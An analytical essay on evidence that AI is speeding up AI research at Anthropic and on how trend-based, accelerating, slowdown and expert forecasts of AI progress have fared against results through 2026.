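In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

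The index has weaknesses. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were. Anthropic therefore both chose the method and used its own product to do the grading. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, though help with the other tasks would add to that.

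METR found that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. This is better evidence, because METR is independent and looked at the pace of progress itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the investigation and could see results from unreleased models. METR thinks the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

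The other figures on AI's contribution vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Speedup | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8x | Anthropic |
| How much faster Anthropic's staff think they work | 4x in April, up to 12x in October 2026 | The staff themselves |
| How much more productive technical workers say AI makes them | 1.4–2x | METR's survey |
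| Pace of progress in Anthropic's models | 1.7x | Anthropic, in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Pace of progress in Anthropic's models | 1.9x | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Individual output seems to have risen much more than the pace of progress, as Amdahl's law would predict. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. METR considers the 12x figure very weak evidence because it comes from informal polls on Slack.

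The 1.9x figure should also be treated with some caution, because the earlier pace METR compared it with may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

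Public data don't show the same speedup. The best score on Epoch AI's index was rising at about 14 points a year up to September 2026. METR's figure includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, so the speedup may not have reached the public yet, or Anthropic may have sped up without the whole field doing so. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's data on its own research work is also evidence against a speedup. Faster progress only in easily checked skills would explain both METR's figure and Naam's finding, because those skills would improve first and are the ones benchmarks test.

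A doubled pace also doesn't mean that the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout, and a product of 0.6 would be enough to make algorithms improve more than twice as fast. To show that the threshold has been crossed, researchers would need to know how much each new model adds to research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. METR saw no convincing evidence of obstacles that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

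Even a single lasting increase in pace would bring the forecast dates much closer. If METR's time horizon had been doubling every 131 days and began to grow 1.9 times as fast from February 2026, it would double every 69 days and reach a work-year in mid-2027 instead of September 2028.

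## Which kind of forecast has done better so far?

By the end of 2026, the target dates of several forecasts had arrived. Forecasters who extended a trend mostly guessed too low, and those who predicted a slowdown did worse. But nearly all these results come from the same two years, when AI progress sped up, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of results from different periods would be.

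### Extended trends

In March 2025, METR's trend line had a doubling time of about 207 days. Anthropic had released the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the month before, and its time horizon was about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 1.67 doublings later, so the trend line implied a horizon of 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, which means the horizon had doubled every 97 days.

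The forecast started from an unreliable estimate. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours and on none that take two to four hours. METR's fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Still, the error in that estimate would have to be large to explain why the forecast was too low. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, and the forecast would have reached that only if the true starting horizon had been 100 minutes.

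METR's more tentative 2025 suggestion, that time horizons double every three to five months, implied a horizon of 5 to 14 hours for Opus 4.6, which was about right. The long-run slope gave a worse forecast, although critics had good reasons to distrust the faster one, which was based on six models.

Cotra, who had come third out of 421 people in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, made a similar mistake in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but Opus 4.6 got halfway there within a month. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra raised her forecast to over 100 hours.

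The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a second test. Extending its earlier trend of 6 points a year from June 2024 gives about 143 for September 2026, but the best score by then was 162.5. Nobody published that forecast in 2024, because the index dates from 2025.

The slope measured after the speedup has done much better. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast that the best models would keep improving by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points a year on the ECI, since GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's scale and 20 points above it on the ECI. The forecast implies a gain of 14 points from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to the start of September 2026, and the actual gain was 12.5. Most of the forecast is still untested because it runs until October 2028, for which they forecast a time horizon of 17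 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Trend extrapolation therefore worked well while the slope stayed the same, and failed when the slope changed.

### *AI 2027*: a trend with acceleration added

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that progress would speed up. In its forecast, each doubling of the time horizon could take less time than the last, and AI would do more and more of the research.

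Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 39 months instead of 60, and the horizon becomes infinite after five years. But the first three take 16 months instead of 18, so an accelerating forecast and an ordinary exponential one are hard to tell apart for the first year or two, even if they give very different arrival dates.

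AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions with what happened. For each measure, the group divided actual progress by predicted progress, so a grade of 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted. The average grade across categories of prediction was about 0.65. The average across the 15 individual predictions was 0.75, but seven of those are about compute, which the group thinks gives compute too much weight.

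The scenario's predictions varied a lot in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, while the leading company in the scenario reaches that value in June.

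For the time horizon at 80% reliability, the forecast's accuracy depends on which version is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on a graph the group had published with an error in it. The first comparison is a fairer test of the model, and the second is a fairer test of what readers were told.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The authors' forecasts had also moved later during 2025, but they moved earlier again in 2026. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, close to the original scenario.

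One reason was new evidence of acceleration. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and at the start of that year its authors thought actual progress was behind schedule. Then METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this several months ahead of the scenario. It adds that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

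The matching figures are partly a coincidence. The scenario's 1.9 compares research with and without AI, while METR's figure compares the pace of progress in two periods, and AI probably caused only part of the increase between them. Even so, the scenario correctly forecast that AI would noticeably speed up AI research by 2026, which a straight trend line could not have predicted.

### Predicted slowdowns

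The best-known forecast of a slowdown came from a team at the Wharton business school in February 2026. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed.

The paper shows the curve's ceiling on a chart without giving a number, but it can be roughly estimated. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The newest model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. If the curve ran close to that horizon and was already past its inflection point, its ceiling was below about five and a half hours.

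By then, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5, which the fit left out, at 4 hours 49 minutes. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper appeared. Anthropic's was Opus 4.6, which scored 12 hours, more than twice the ceiling. Its confidence interval barely includes the ceiling, so that result alone might have been due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation now that Claude Mythos Preview has scored at least 16 hours, a result METR published in May.

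The team's fitting method probably contributed to the error. The team minimised squared errors in hours, whereas METR minimises them in logarithms. An estimate of 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon is wrong by a factor of two but by only 4 minutes. An estimate that is 10% too low for a model with a 160-minute horizon is wrong by 16 minutes, which counts 16 times as much once squared. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and a short lull among them looks like a plateau.

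The same paper also makes a component forecast with dates, which is rarer. It treats ability as a base model's ability multiplied by its reasoning ability, and gives each its own S-curve. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential line until about July 2026 and then flattens.

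This forecast was too low even before the predicted flattening began. METR's original line gives a horizon of about four hours in spring 2026, a quarter of what Claude Mythos Preview achieved. The paper also allows for continued growth if there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning. This condition is sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because a defender could count almost any later improvement as the breakthrough.

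The paper says that it doesn't aim to give a rigorous forecast, and that researchers should judge competing models by how well they predict new data. So far, the exponential model has predicted new data better. A later version, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the paper's argument and calls for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

The failure of one S-curve is weak evidence against S-curves in general. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's results, including one that levels off, and finds that all four fit equally well but give very different forecasts. The horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, but could reach that length as early as July 2028 if the curve bends upwards on a logarithmic chart.

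*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Redwood Research also worried about a slowdown for this reason. It hadn't shown up in the ECI by September 2026, but the forecast period runs through the end of 2027.

### Expert judgement

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress that year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The starting scores in the table include OpenAI's o3 results where available.

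| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

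These forecasts were good for the benchmarks but poor for revenue. On Cybench, the benchmark where they were furthest off, some forecasters argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the trend in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected the score to rise sharply because they thought it was on the steep part of an S-curve, but it didn't. Many extended a trend of revenue doubling or tripling every year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

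The same people did less well on risks. Their median estimates of the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the level in all three areas. Answering 50% to each question would have given a slightly smaller average squared error. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but Epoch AI also cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts with biology.

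The State of AI Report, an annual review, has kept a longer record. It made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Whether getting 48% correct is good depends on how bold the predictions were, since a forecaster could get 90% right by predicting only things that were nearly certain.

The dates forecast for AI's arrival haven't been reached yet, so the forecasts can only be compared with later ones. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the forecast for general AI went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025.

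Large moves to earlier dates suggest that forecasters now think their previous forecasts were too late. If they could have known that their date would keep moving earlier, they should have moved it straight away. A move to a later date is less informative than it looks, because it can happen without any bad news about AI. Suppose someone thinks AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median ten years ahead. If a year passes and AI doesn't arrive, the median is still ten years ahead, so the forecast date is a year later.

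### How much can two years of results prove?

METR's trend, Cotra's forecast, the Wharton curve and the revenue survey all missed for much the same reason, which is that AI improved or spread faster in 2025 and early 2026 than it had before. The four misses are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If progress had slowed in those years, the Wharton team would look perceptive and *AI 2027* would look much worse.

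The choice of examples also makes trend lines look better than they are. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* groups the Wharton fit with solar power forecasts that wrongly predicted, year after year, that growth in new capacity would level off. But its author chose those examples because they failed. People remember METR's line because it kept going, and nobody has made a comparable list of AI trends that broke soon after someone extended them.

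METR's trend line also leaves out disappointing results, because it counts only record-setting models. *tdko's Shortform* points out that METR gave a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a time horizon of only 39 minutes when o3's was about 90. METR also doesn't test every model, and by September 2026 its chart had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

A forecast that names a number of hours is hard to grade because METR's measurements are in dispute, especially at 80% reliability, the level *AI 2027* was graded on. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures at that level are about ten times too high, because METR ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the figures should perhaps be 20% higher. According to Fithian, 29% of the tasks also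 have no valid human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

Longer tasks may also change what the horizon means. Cotra observes that nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, whereas a project that would take one person a year is mostly a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on much longer projects by dividing them up. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in underlying ability. She doubts this would work completely, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

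Predicting an index is also different from predicting when AI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil could agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do all remote work, because they interpret the scores differently.

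Forecasters who reason from components have mostly avoided being wrong because they haven't named dates. Robin Hanson's survey of subfields implied a wait of centuries, which nobody can check yet. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast depends on a slowdown in compute that hasn't happened. Erdil did commit to a number, and Nvidia's revenue has since grown faster than he expected. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series. It finds that he was wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind. Even after two years, it marks his main prediction, that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, as open.

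Component accounts have better predicted what AI would still be unable to do. People who reason this way had long said that AI lacked judgement and had trouble handling vague goals. In tests METR published in November 2026, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap between benchmark trends and real work that Naam found at OpenAI also appears in Google's data. Someone who extended METR's trend line in 2025 would have underestimated how well AI did on METR's tasks in 2026, but could still have overestimated how much of a researcher's job it could do.
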